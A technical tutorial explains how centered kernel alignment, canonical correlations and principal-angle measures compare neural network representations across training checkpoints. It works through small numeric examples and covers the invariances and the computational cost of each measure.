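# Centered kernel alignment and subspace measures for comparing neural network representations during training

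## Representations, checkpoints and what a similarity score compares

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a score between 0 and 1 for how similar two sets of neural network activations are. A researcher runs the same inputs through two networks, or through two saved versions of one network, and records the activations. The score is high if inputs that are close together in one set of activations are also close together in the other. Subspace measures also score similarity, but they use the angles between the subspaces that the two sets of activations span.

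Researchers use centered kernel alignment (CKA) and subspace measures to track how a network's internal representations change during training. A falling loss shows that the network is getting better at its task, but not which layers changed or when they stopped changing. According to *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026), CKA has become a standard tool for tracking these changes in language models.

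CKA scores close to 1 can be hard to interpret. *PRISM* (2026), a study of successive training stages in language models, compares models before and after reinforcement learning and always finds CKA above 0.998, although the same reinforcement learning raised the models' benchmark scores. The representations may have barely changed, or they may have changed along directions with so little variance that CKA gives them almost no weight. The score may also have moved by a meaningful amount that looks tiny because closely related models all score near 1. Error from using a limited number of inputs is a fourth possibility, and it calls for a different fix. Only this error is noise in the strict sense, though one complaint about CKA is that it is too noisy to show what finetuning does.

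### The activation matrix

BERT base is a language model with 12 hidden layers of 768 neurons each. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) studied it in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, using sentences from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by how the two sentences relate. Suppose a researcher picks 1,000 inputs from MNLI and one layer of the model. Each input produces a row of 768 numbers at that layer, one per neuron. Together, these rows form a matrix X with n = 1,000 rows and p = 768 columns. This matrix is the layer's *representation*, and the 1,000 inputs are the *probe set*.

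BERT produces 768 numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), so there are several ways to represent a whole input. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of similarity measures, tests both the single token that feeds the final classifier and the average over all tokens. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) gives every token position its own row. Image networks require a similar choice, because a convolutional layer has c channels at each of h × w positions. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) describes two options, which are to count every position as another example, leaving c columns, or to flatten everything into h × w × c columns. The choice can change n and p by a factor of hundreds, and several of the problems with these scores depend on how n compares with p.

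The matrix can be read in two directions. A row is one example as the whole layer represents it, a point in a space with p axes. A column is one neuron's responses to the whole probe set, a vector with n entries. Raghu and colleagues took the column view and defined a layer as the subspace that its neurons' vectors span. CKA starts from the rows, and from how near they lie to one another. Either way, both matrices must come from the same examples in the same order, while the number of neurons may differ. (Some papers, including that of Ding and colleagues, put neurons in the rows, so their formulas look transposed.)

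### Centering, principal components and the singular value decomposition

The first step is nearly always *centering*, which means subtracting each column's mean from that column. If a neuron's activation goes up by 5 for every input, the differences between its activations stay the same, and the next layer's bias can absorb the shift. Here is a made-up layer with two neurons and four examples.

| Example | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1, centered | Neuron 2, centered |
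|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 2 | −2 | −1 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

From here on, X means the centered matrix. A direction in activation space is a unit vector v whose p entries weight the neurons. Xv gives each example's position along that direction, and the variance along it is ‖Xv‖²/(n − 1), where ‖Xv‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Xv. The first *principal component* is the direction with the largest variance, and each later component is the direction with the largest variance at right angles to all earlier ones. In the table, the two neurons mostly rise and fall together, so the first component is their equal mix, (1, 1)/√2, with variance 6. The second is their difference, (1, −1)/√2, with variance 2/3, so the first component carries 90% of the total variance.

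The *singular value decomposition* delivers all of this at once. It writes the matrix as X = UΣVᵀ, where

- the columns of V are the principal components, with one entry per neuron;
- Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, and the variance along component i is σᵢ²/(n − 1);
- the columns of U have one entry per example and hold the examples' positions along each component, rescaled to length 1.

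The toy layer's singular values are √18 ≈ 4.24 and √2 ≈ 1.41. The first column of U is (½, −½, ½, −½), which separates A and C from B and D.

Renumbering the neurons, or more generally rotating the axes of activation space by an orthogonal matrix Q, changes X = UΣVᵀ to XQ = UΣ(QᵀV)ᵀ. Only V changes, while U and Σ stay the same. A score built from U and Σ can therefore compare two networks whose neurons don't correspond, as long as the probe set is the same. Comparing their V matrices makes sense only if each neuron in one network corresponds to the neuron with the same number in the other.

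### When neurons correspond and when they do not

Neuron 17 in one network has no particular connection to neuron 17 in a separately trained network. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) gives a short proof that a layer's neurons can be reordered without changing what the network computes. A layer with weights W₁ turns its input z into φ(W₁z), where φ acts on each neuron separately. Shuffling the neurons with a permutation matrix P changes the output to φ(PW₁z) = Pφ(W₁z), which has the same values in a different order. If the next layer uses W₂Pᵀ in place of W₂, the shuffle cancels: W₂PᵀPφ(W₁z) = W₂φ(W₁z). A layer of 768 neurons has 768! possible orders, a number with more than 1,800 digits, and the random seed that sets the initial weights determines which one a training run ends up with.

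If two networks differed only in the order of their neurons, researchers could match the neurons one to one. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, tried this with four image classifiers that differed only in their random initialization. They correlated every unit of one network with every unit of another and paired the best matches. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst near 0.3, so some features had close counterparts and others did not. One explanation they offered is that one network might use six filters to cover the space of human faces while another uses five, which would leave one filter without a partner even though both sets cover the same subspace.

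Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently activate on the same inputs across GPT-2 models trained from five seeds. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) also reports almost no matches between single neurons or small groups of neurons. However, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, permuted the units of one image classifier to align it with another, and could then interpolate between their weights without increasing the loss. How much neurons agree probably depends on the architecture and on how strict the matching criterion is. One-to-one matching is too unreliable to be the basis of a general-purpose similarity score.

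Checkpoints (saved copies of a network's weights at different moments of training) keep their neurons in the same order, because each training step adjusts the existing weights without renumbering the neurons. Neuron 17 at step 200,000 is the same unit as at step 100,000, with somewhat different connections. Finetuning also preserves the order because it starts from the pretrained weights; Crisostomi describes the neuron configuration of finetuned models as fixed by pretraining. The shared history does need to be long enough, however. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) found no rise in loss on the line between the weights of two copies finetuned from one pretrained model, but a clear rise between two models trained from scratch, even when both began from the same random weights.

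The care is needed because a neuron can keep its index and change its job. The measurements here look contradictory at first:

- Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, took the neurons with a close match in other seeds and found that over 80% still had one at the next checkpoint, with more turnover in the middle layers.
- In Llama 3.1 8B, the vocabulary token that a neuron encodes most strongly is the same after instruction tuning in 75.4% of cases, as *Flash Interpretability* (2025) reports.
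- *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) correlates neurons' importance between training stages. From the base model to supervised finetuning the median is 0.97 in one model family and 0.85 in another, and in later stages it exceeds 0.99.
- *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) picks out the 200 neurons most involved in a task, such as refusing a request. Base and instruction-tuned versions share only 8.5% to 29% of them.

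The choice of measure probably explains part of the gap. When many neurons have nearly equal scores, the top 200 can change almost completely while a correlation across all neurons barely changes. All four comparisons depend on each neuron index meaning the same thing at both checkpoints, which justifies comparing the checkpoints in their shared neuron coordinates.

### From neuroscience to CKA

Neuroscientists faced the matching problem first, with no way to match the units of a computer model to the channels of a brain scan, or one person's scan to another's. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed avoiding the problem by tabulating how different each system's responses are to every pair of stimuli, and then comparing the tables. In machine learning, Raghu and colleagues (2017) introduced SVCCA, which drops the low-variance directions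 and then applies canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method that finds pairs of directions, one from each representation, along which the examples line up best. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that many of these correlations keep changing long after a network's performance has levelled off. They took these to be noise and introduced PWCCA, a weighted average that gives them less weight. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, returned to comparing tables of similarities between examples and proposed CKA, whose linear version is equivalent to statistics from 1951 and 1976. The ReSi benchmark now covers 24 similarity measures.

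### What researchers compare

**Layer with layer.** Comparing the layers of one network shows where along its depth the representation changes. Kornblith and colleagues built an image classifier with each layer repeated eight times and used CKA to show that more than half of the network was very similar to the last layer. Simple classifiers trained on each layer's activations stopped gaining accuracy less than halfway through the network, which confirmed that the extra depth did not improve accuracy. *Logic Before Language* (2026) makes the same comparison at successive checkpoints of language models. Many layers are similar early in training, and later they separate into distinct blocks.

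Comparing networks trained from different random seeds is meant to show how much of a representation comes from the data and architecture, and how much from chance. Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on correctly labelled images and five on the same images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. Early layers were equally similar in both groups. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels resembled one another much more, while the memorizing networks were as far from each other as from the networks trained on true labels. The distance between two networks that differ only in their seed is also a useful unit for measuring other changes. Ding and colleagues count a change as detectable once it exceeds that distance.

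Comparing a layer's representations at different checkpoints shows when they change. Raghu and colleagues compared every layer throughout training with its final state and found that layers near the input broadly settle first, so they froze those layers early to save computation. Comparing with the final checkpoint shows how far a layer is from its final state, while comparing with the previous checkpoint shows how fast it is changing. Representations can also settle well before performance does. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), models trained on geometric tasks about city positions had essentially fixed representations after about 15% of training, judging by plots of principal components, while accuracy kept rising.

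**Pretrained with finetuned.** Finetuning continues from the pretrained weights, so this is also a checkpoint comparison, but the data have changed, and usually the task as well. The researcher must therefore choose between the old and new data for the probe set. The usual question is where in the network the change happened. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) compares the model after each epoch (one pass through the finetuning data) with the pretrained model and treats a fall in CKA as drift. Neyshabur and colleagues finetuned an image classifier on chest X-rays and found that its CKA with the pretrained model was 0.62 in the first layer and 0.05 in the last block, compared with the 0.998 in *PRISM*. CKA can therefore register finetuning, but it has difficulty when finetuning changes the large-scale arrangement of the activations very little.

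### Invariance, sensitivity and specificity

A measure is *invariant* to a transformation if applying the transformation to either representation leaves the score unchanged. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists the transformations that matter most. Permutations reorder the neurons. Orthogonal transformations rotate or reflect the activation space, and include permutations. Invertible linear transformations include orthogonal ones, and can also stretch some directions more than others. Affine transformations add a constant shift to an invertible linear transformation. Isotropic scaling multiplies every activation by the same number.

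Rotating the toy layer preserves all distances between examples, but stretching neuron 2 by a factor of ten changes them. Before the stretch, example A is slightly nearer to D (distance 4.2) than to B (4.5). Afterwards, it is much nearer to B (20) than to D (30). A following linear layer could undo the stretch, so it is debatable whether a similarity measure should ignore it. Much of the disagreement between CKA and CCA comes from that choice.

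A measure's formula determines its invariances, and the score cannot detect any change to which the measure is invariant. A comparison between networks trained from two seeds must ignore the order of the neurons, but a comparison between two checkpoints of the same run need not. If training only rotated a whole layer's activations between the checkpoints, linear CKA would be exactly 1, even though the activity of individual neurons had changed.

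Ding and colleagues call a similarity measure *sensitive* if it responds to changes that affect what a network can do, and *specific* if it does not respond to other changes. They test both properties experimentally, using a collection of representations and a measurable function, such as how accurately a simple classifier can read a sentence's sentiment from the activations. They take the most accurate representation as a reference and compute each of the others' distance from it, both in accuracy and under the similarity measure. A good measure ranks the others in roughly the same order as the accuracy gaps do.

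Whether two representations count as similar depends on the similarity function, and there is no ground truth to check the answer against. In ReSi, Klabunde and colleagues used two substitutes. First, they assumed that models with different predictions have different representations, though the difference may come from the final classifier instead. Second, they trained groups of models that should have different representations, for instance some on true labels and others on random ones. This works only if the groups' representations do differ. Comparing outputs alone is not enough, because two models can give much the same outputs from quite different representations.

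## How centered kernel alignment is computed

To compute CKA, a researcher runs both networks on the same inputs, centers the columns of the two activation matrices, and uses each matrix to compute a table of similarities between inputs. The score is the inner product of the two tables, rescaled so that it cannot exceed 1.

Call the inputs A, B, C and D, and take three vectors with one entry per input:

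- u₁ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1), which separates A and B from C and D;
- u₂ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1), which separates A and C from B and D;
- u₃ = ½(1, −1, −1, 1), which separates A and D from B and C.

Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be vectors of length 1 whose entries sum to zero, with any two of them at right angles. Let X hold a layer's activations at one checkpoint, and Y the same layer's activations at a later one. Neuron 1's activations are 10u₁ at both checkpoints, while neuron 2's change from u₂ to u₃.

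| Input | X, neuron 1 | X, neuron 2 | Y, neuron 1 | Y, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| B | 5 | −0.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| C | −5 | 0.5 | −5 | −0.5 |
| D | −5 | −0.5 | −5 | 0.5 |

The change affects what a later layer can do. A linear classifier can separate A and C from B and D in X by the sign of neuron 2, but no linear classifier can separate them in Y.

### Centering

The columns of X and Y already sum to zero, but the columns of real activation matrices rarely do. Subtracting each column's mean centers the matrix, which is the same as multiplying it on the left by the *centering matrix* H = I − 11ᵀ/n, where I is the n-by-n identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones.

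Skipping centering can raise or lower the score. Suppose one neuron's activations on the four inputs are 5.5, 4.5, 5.5, 4.5 and another's are 5.5, 4.5, 4.5, 5.5. These are u₂ and u₃ with 5 added to every entry, so the neurons are uncorrelated and their CKA is 0. Without centering, the shared offset would raise the score to 0.98.

Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012), in *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, give an example of the opposite error. To choose kernels (functions that assign a similarity to every pair of examples) for learning algorithms, they scored each kernel by how well its similarities agreed with the labels. In their example, every point is at one of two positions, and the position determines the label. The centered score is 1, as it should be, but an uncentered version from 2001 gives 0.71 when half the points are at each position. They also measured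 the correlation between a kernel's score and its accuracy on five datasets. It was at least 0.94 on every dataset with centering, but −0.45 on one dataset without it.

### Gram matrices and HSIC

The Gram matrices of X and Y are K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry of K for two examples is the inner product of their rows of X, which for A and B is 5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 24.75. The entry is positive when the two examples lie on the same side of the mean and negative when they lie on opposite sides.

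| | K: A | K: B | K: C | K: D | L: A | L: B | L: C | L: D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.25 | 24.75 | −24.75 | −25.25 | 25.25 | 24.75 | −25.25 | −24.75 |
| B | 24.75 | 25.25 | −25.25 | −24.75 | 24.75 | 25.25 | −24.75 | −25.25 |
| C | −24.75 | −25.25 | 25.25 | 24.75 | −25.25 | −24.75 | 25.25 | 24.75 |
| D | −25.25 | −24.75 | 24.75 | 25.25 | −24.75 | −25.25 | 24.75 | 25.25 |

Both tables are 4 by 4 because there are four inputs. The number of neurons doesn't affect their size, so CKA can compare layers of different widths.

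To take the inner product of K and L, multiply the entries in matching positions and add up the results. Each row contributes 25.25² + 24.75² + 2 × 25.25 × 24.75 = 2,500, so the total is 10,000. Dividing by (n − 1)² = 9 gives the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), about 1,111. The general formula is

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²,

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The two copies of H do the centering, so the formula also works for Gram matrices built from raw activations. HKH takes each entry of K, subtracts the mean of its row and the mean of its column, and adds back the mean of the whole matrix. Cortes and colleagues show that this gives the same result as centering the activations first.

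Statisticians introduced HSIC in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent. Kornblith and colleagues point out that with some kernels, an HSIC of zero implies independence. With the *linear kernel* used here, which is the plain inner product, zero only means that no neuron in one layer is linearly correlated with any neuron in the other. This estimator also overestimates HSIC on small probe sets, which debiased CKA corrects.

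### Normalizing

If every activation in X were ten times larger, HSIC would be a hundred times larger, although the arrangement of the examples would be the same. CKA removes this dependence on scale by dividing by the HSIC of each Gram matrix with itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L)).

The factors of (n − 1)² cancel. Each row of K contributes 2 × 25.25² + 2 × 24.75² = 2,500.25 to the inner product of K with itself, for a total of 10,001. L has the same total. So

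CKA = 10,000 / √(10,001 × 10,001) = 10,000 / 10,001 ≈ 0.9999.

Neuron 2 now separates the inputs in a completely different way, but the score is only 0.0001 below 1. This is because neuron 2 has a hundredth of neuron 1's variance, and CKA squares the variances.

Kornblith and colleagues measured how much the normalization matters. They trained ten image classifiers from different seeds and, for each layer of one network, looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA found the correct layer 99.3% of the time. Linear HSIC found it only 22.2% of the time, probably because a layer with large activations has a high HSIC with almost every other layer.

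*Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) uses the same inner product to study the distance between the two centered Gram matrices instead of their normalized product. In the example, this distance is √(10,001 + 10,001 − 2 × 10,000) = √2, apart from constant factors, while each matrix has a length of about 100. Unlike CKA, the distance depends on scale, so it would change if all of a layer's activations doubled.

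### The same score from features

For the linear kernel, there is a second route to CKA that never forms the Gram matrices. Write out the inner product of K and L in terms of individual activations, with i and j running over examples, k over the neurons of X, and l over the neurons of Y:

Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ = Σᵢⱼ Σₖₗ XᵢₖXⱼₖYᵢₗYⱼₗ = Σₖₗ (Σᵢ XᵢₖYᵢₗ)(Σⱼ XⱼₖYⱼₗ) = Σₖₗ (xₖ · yₗ)².

Here xₖ and yₗ are columns of X and Y. The middle step only changes the order of the sums. On the left are products between examples, and on the right are products between neurons. The right-hand side is the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX. Writing ‖M‖ for the Frobenius norm of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, linear CKA becomes

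CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

In the example, the only nonzero entry of YᵀX is 10u₁ · 10u₁ = 100, because all the other pairs of columns are at right angles. The numerator is therefore 10,000. Both XᵀX and YᵀY have 100 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each has norm √10,001, and the score is again 10,000/10,001.

For centered columns, xₖ · yₗ divided by n − 1 is the covariance of the two neurons. Linear HSIC is therefore the sum of the squared covariances over every pair of neurons, one from each layer, so it doesn't require matching neurons one to one. CKA cannot be negative because this sum of squares cannot be.

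Linear CKA existed long before it was applied to neural networks. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues note in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) that it is commonly known as the RV coefficient, which is the 1976 statistic mentioned earlier. The 1951 statistic is Tucker's congruence coefficient.

### CKA as the cosine of an angle

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two centered Gram matrices when each is treated as a vector with n² entries. It equals the inner product of these vectors divided by the product of their lengths. CKA therefore cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 only if one centered Gram matrix is a multiple of the other.

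Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, proposed reporting the angle itself, arccos(CKA), now known as *angular CKA*. It runs from 0° for a perfect match to 90° for a CKA of 0. A cosine is nearly flat close to zero degrees, so high CKA scores squeeze quite different angles together:

| CKA | Angle |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° |
| 0.9 | 25.8° |
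| 0.99 | 8.1° |
| 0.998 | 3.6° |
| 0.9999 | 0.8° |

The 0.998 from *PRISM* therefore corresponds to more than four times the angle in the worked example. But taking the arccosine never changes which of two pairs is more similar. It makes small changes near 1 easier to read, but it also magnifies sampling error there, so it doesn't help distinguish those changes from noise.

Williams and colleagues show that the angle satisfies the *triangle inequality*, meaning that the distance from a first representation to a third is never more than the distance from the first to the second plus that from the second to the third. The quantity 1 − CKA can violate this inequality. Suppose the Gram matrices of three checkpoints lie along an arc, 30° apart. Then 1 − CKA is 0.13 for each step but 0.5 from the first checkpoint to the last, which is more than the two steps combined. The angles are 30° for each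 step and 60° from first to last, so the steps sum to the total. The angle is therefore the better measure for comparing the length of a training path with the distance between its ends.

*Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (Lange, Kwok and colleagues, 2022) uses this geometry to treat a network's successive layers as steps along a path from input to output, and measures the length and direction of each step. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) uses angular CKA on 1,000 examples to measure how different two copies of a network become after a small change to one copy's weights. It uses the angle because, like the paper's other measures, the angle increases as networks become less similar.

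### What leaves the score unchanged

Rotating the activation space replaces X with XQ, where Q is orthogonal. The Gram matrix of XQ is XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, since QQᵀ is the identity, so CKA stays the same even if the two networks' activations are rotated differently. Multiplying all activations by a constant c multiplies the Gram matrix by c², which the normalization divides out. Centering removes any constant shift. *From Coordinate Matching to Structural Alignment* (2026) proves that if one representation is a rotated, uniformly scaled and shifted copy of another, their centered Gram matrices differ only by a positive factor, so the cosine between them is 1.

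Stretching single directions, by contrast, can change CKA. If an invertible matrix A turns X into XA, the Gram matrix becomes XAAᵀXᵀ, and in general AAᵀ doesn't cancel. In the worked example, multiplying neuron 2's activations by ten at both checkpoints makes the columns 10u₁ and 10u₂ in X, and 10u₁ and 10u₃ in Y. The numerator is still 10,000, but each Gram matrix's inner product with itself is now 20,000, so CKA falls from 0.9999 to 0.5, even though the next layer could undo the stretch. CKA can also fall below 1 when a layer is compared with its own stretched copy. For the two-neuron layer in the previous section, stretching neuron 2 tenfold gives a CKA of 0.91 between the original and the copy.

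Both results arise because linear CKA depends only on the distances between examples within each representation. Alvarez (2026) proves in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* that replacing each entry of the Gram matrix with −½ times the squared distance between the two examples gives the same matrix after centering. For rows xᵢ and xⱼ of X, −½‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² equals xᵢ · xⱼ − ½‖xᵢ‖² − ½‖xⱼ‖². Subtracting row and column means removes the last two terms, since each depends on only one of i and j. In the worked example, A and B are 1 apart at both checkpoints, and so are C and D. The other four distances are either 10 or √101 ≈ 10.05 and only swap these values from X to Y, so no distance changes by more than half a percent.

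### The RBF kernel and its bandwidth

Any valid kernel can take the place of the inner product. The usual alternative is the *radial basis function* (RBF) or Gaussian kernel, whose Gram matrix has the entries

Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / (2σ²)).

An entry of the RBF Gram matrix is 1 when two examples have identical representations and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The *bandwidth* σ sets how quickly it falls. As *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) explains, a small bandwidth emphasizes local structure, meaning which examples are close neighbors. The RBF kernel corresponds to an inner product of vectors with infinitely many features, so we can't center the feature columns explicitly and instead center the Gram matrix directly with H.

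Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between examples, computed separately for each representation. If all activations double, the median distance and σ also double, so the Gram matrix is unchanged. With a fixed σ, RBF CKA would lose its invariance to uniform scaling.

RBF CKA is almost the same as linear CKA when the bandwidth σ is large. A large σ makes the exponent in the RBF kernel small, and exp(−u) is close to 1 − u for small u, so each entry of the RBF Gram matrix is close to 1 minus a multiple of the squared distance. Centering removes the 1 and leaves a matrix nearly proportional to the centered linear Gram matrix. Alvarez shows that the gap between the two scores shrinks in proportion to 1/σ², with σ measured in units of the median distance. How large σ must be depends on the data's *eccentricity*, the ratio of the largest distance between two examples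 to the median distance. A few far-away examples raise this ratio, so a larger σ is needed to bring the two scores close together.

The evidence on whether the kernel matters is mixed. In the layer-matching test on image classifiers, RBF CKA was right 99.1% of the time with σ at 0.4 of the median distance and 99.3% at 0.8, about the same as linear CKA, but only 80.6% at 0.2. Kornblith and colleagues therefore used the linear kernel by default, and Csiszárik and colleagues cite those results as their reason for doing the same. According to *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025), CKA in practice almost always means linear CKA. In an appendix, however, Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on ten translation models built as Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and the RBF kernel did better. On activations taken after the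 residual connection (which adds a sublayer's input to its output), linear CKA matched 73.6% of sublayers correctly, and RBF CKA with σ at 0.4 of the median distance matched 98.1%. At the three other places tested within a sublayer, the RBF kernel led by between 1 and 14 percentage points. These results weaken the case for using the linear kernel by default on language models.

However, a narrower kernel doesn't lower the near-perfect score in the worked example. With σ = 4, where the median distance is 10, RBF CKA between X and Y is 0.999998, even closer to 1 than the linear score. X and Y differ only in the distances between far-apart inputs, and a narrow kernel gives all of those pairs small entries.

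### The cost of each form

For representations with p neurons, computation with the Gram matrices grows with n²p, and memory grows with n². Computation with the linear feature form grows with np², and only p by p matrices need to be stored. *SOTAlign* (2026), a method for aligning vision and language models, uses the feature form for this reason. Neither form requires a matrix decomposition such as singular value decomposition.

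The better choice depends on whether there are more examples or more neurons. For 100,000 tokens at a layer with 768 neurons, a Gram matrix has 10 billion entries and takes up 40 gigabytes at four bytes per entry, while XᵀX has about 590,000 entries and takes up 2.4 megabytes. For 1,000 images at a convolutional layer with 96 channels and 32 × 32 positions, flattened into 98,304 columns, the Gram matrix has only 1 million entries, while XᵀX has nearly 10 billion.

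The feature form also saves memory on large probe sets. XᵀX, YᵀY and YᵀX are sums over examples, so a program can add them up batch by batch, correct for the column means at the end, and get the exact score without holding all the activations at once. RBF CKA cannot be computed this way because its kernel depends on the distance between every pair of examples.

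## How subspace measures are computed

In the four-input example, CKA was 0.9999 even though neuron 2 changed how it separated the inputs. A subspace measure can give the same pair of layers a much lower score because it ignores how strongly each neuron responds. It represents each layer as the set of all signals that weighted sums of its neurons can produce, then scores how closely the two sets align.

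At the earlier checkpoint, the columns of X are 10u₁ and u₂. Each column has one entry per input, and the weighted sums of the two columns form a plane, called the *column space* of X. At the later checkpoint, the columns of Y are 10u₁ and u₃, which span a different plane. The two planes share the line along u₁ and are otherwise at right angles, like adjoining walls of a room.

### Principal angles

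A single angle describes how two lines are oriented relative to each other, but larger subspaces require several, called *principal angles*. Camille Jordan introduced them in 1875, according to *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019). The first angle, θ₁, is the smallest between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second, θ₂, is the smallest between vectors perpendicular to the first pair, and so on until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left. In the example, θ₁ is 0° because both planes contain u₁. The remaining directions are u₂ in one plane and u₃ in the other, so θ₂ is 90°.

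Nobody needs to search through pairs of vectors to find these angles. The calculation has three steps:

1. Find an orthonormal basis for each column space, meaning a matrix Q_X whose columns have length 1, are at right angles to one another and span the same space as the columns of X. The columns of U in the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ will do, leaving out any whose singular value is zero. Do the same for Y.
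2. Multiply the bases to get Q_XᵀQ_Y.
3. Take the singular values of this product. They are the cosines of the principal angles.

Step 3 works because every unit vector in the column space of X has the form Q_X a, and every unit vector in the column space of Y has the form Q_Y b, where a and b are unit vectors. The cosine of the angle between them is aᵀ(Q_XᵀQ_Y)b, whose largest value is the largest singular value of Q_XᵀQ_Y. This value is cos θ₁. Repeating the argument with vectors orthogonal to the first pair gives the second singular value and θ₂. Björck and Golub (1973) based their algorithms on this result in *Numerical methods for computing angles between linear subspaces*, and *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) repeats the derivation.

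In the example, Q_X has the columns u₁ and u₂, and Q_Y has u₁ and u₃. Their product has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so its singular values are 1 and 0. Step 1 removed the factor of 10 on neuron 1.

Small angles, such as those between neighboring checkpoints, are hard to compute from their cosines. In single precision, which stores about seven digits, the cosine of an angle below roughly 0.02° is hard to tell from 1. Björck and Golub instead compute the sines, which are the singular values of Q_Y − Q_X(Q_XᵀQ_Y), the matrix left after subtracting from Q_Y its projection onto the column space of X. They also show that errors in the activations can cause larger errors in the angles when a matrix's largest singular value is many times its smallest. That ratio is 10 for X, but it is much higher in a layer with near-duplicate neurons.

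### Canonical correlations are cosines

CCA finds a weighted sum of the neurons in X and a weighted sum of the neurons in Y that correlate as strongly as possible across the probe set. It then finds the next best pair, with each new sum uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own layer. The correlation between two centered vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, which is also the cosine of the angle between them. CCA therefore finds the principal angles, and each canonical correlation ρᵢ equals cos θᵢ, as *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* (2026) notes. In the example, the correlations are 1 and 0.

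Multiplying X by an invertible matrix mixes its neurons linearly but doesn't change its column space, so every canonical correlation stays the same. Multiplying neuron 2's activations by 10 at both checkpoints lowered CKA from 0.9999 to 0.5, but it leaves the canonical correlations at 1 and 0. Adding a constant to a neuron's activations doesn't change the correlations either.

This invariance makes CCA uninformative when a layer has too many neurons for the number of examples. Centered columns over n examples lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions. For the four inputs, this is the three-dimensional space spanned by u₁, u₂ and u₃. If each checkpoint had a third neuron that was not a weighted sum of the other two, both column spaces would fill this space, and all three correlations would be 1 regardless of what the neurons computed. Kornblith and colleagues prove that no measure with this invariance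 can distinguish representations that fill the whole space. CCA on a 768-neuron layer therefore needs far more than 769 examples. Kornblith and colleagues also point out that some convolutional layers have more neurons than the training set has examples.

### From a list of angles to one score

Let k be the number of principal angles. Four common summaries are:

- **mean CCA**, (ρ₁ + … + ρₖ)/k;
- **mean squared CCA**, (ρ₁² + … + ρₖ²)/k;
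- **Grassmann distance**, √(θ₁² + … + θₖ²);
- **largest principal angle**, θₖ.

The squared singular values of a matrix add up to its squared Frobenius norm, so mean squared CCA also equals ‖Q_XᵀQ_Y‖²/k. This is the *projection overlap* of the two column spaces. The same formula gives the projection overlap of any two k-dimensional subspaces with orthonormal bases. It is the average share of a basis vector's squared length that remains after projection from one subspace onto the other.

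In the four-input example, mean CCA and mean squared CCA are both 0.5, and the Grassmann distance and the largest angle are both 90°. The summaries differ more when the angles are neither 0° nor 90°. Suppose two layers each span ten dimensions. Training could replace one direction and keep the other nine, or it could tilt all ten by 18.4°.

| Summary | One direction of ten replaced | All ten tilted by 18.4° |
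|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Mean squared CCA | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Grassmann distance | 90° | 58.3° |
| Largest angle | 90° | 18.4° |

Mean squared CCA is the same in both cases. The largest angle separates them most clearly, and *Nonlinear compressive reduced basis approximation* describes it as the worst-case misalignment. But in a layer with hundreds of dimensions, losing one direction is enough to make the largest angle 90°. Grassmann distance is the length of the shortest path from one subspace to the other through the space of all k-dimensional subspaces. Like angular CKA, it obeys the triangle inequality. Its maximum is 90° × √k, so distances for two layers are comparable only if k is the same.

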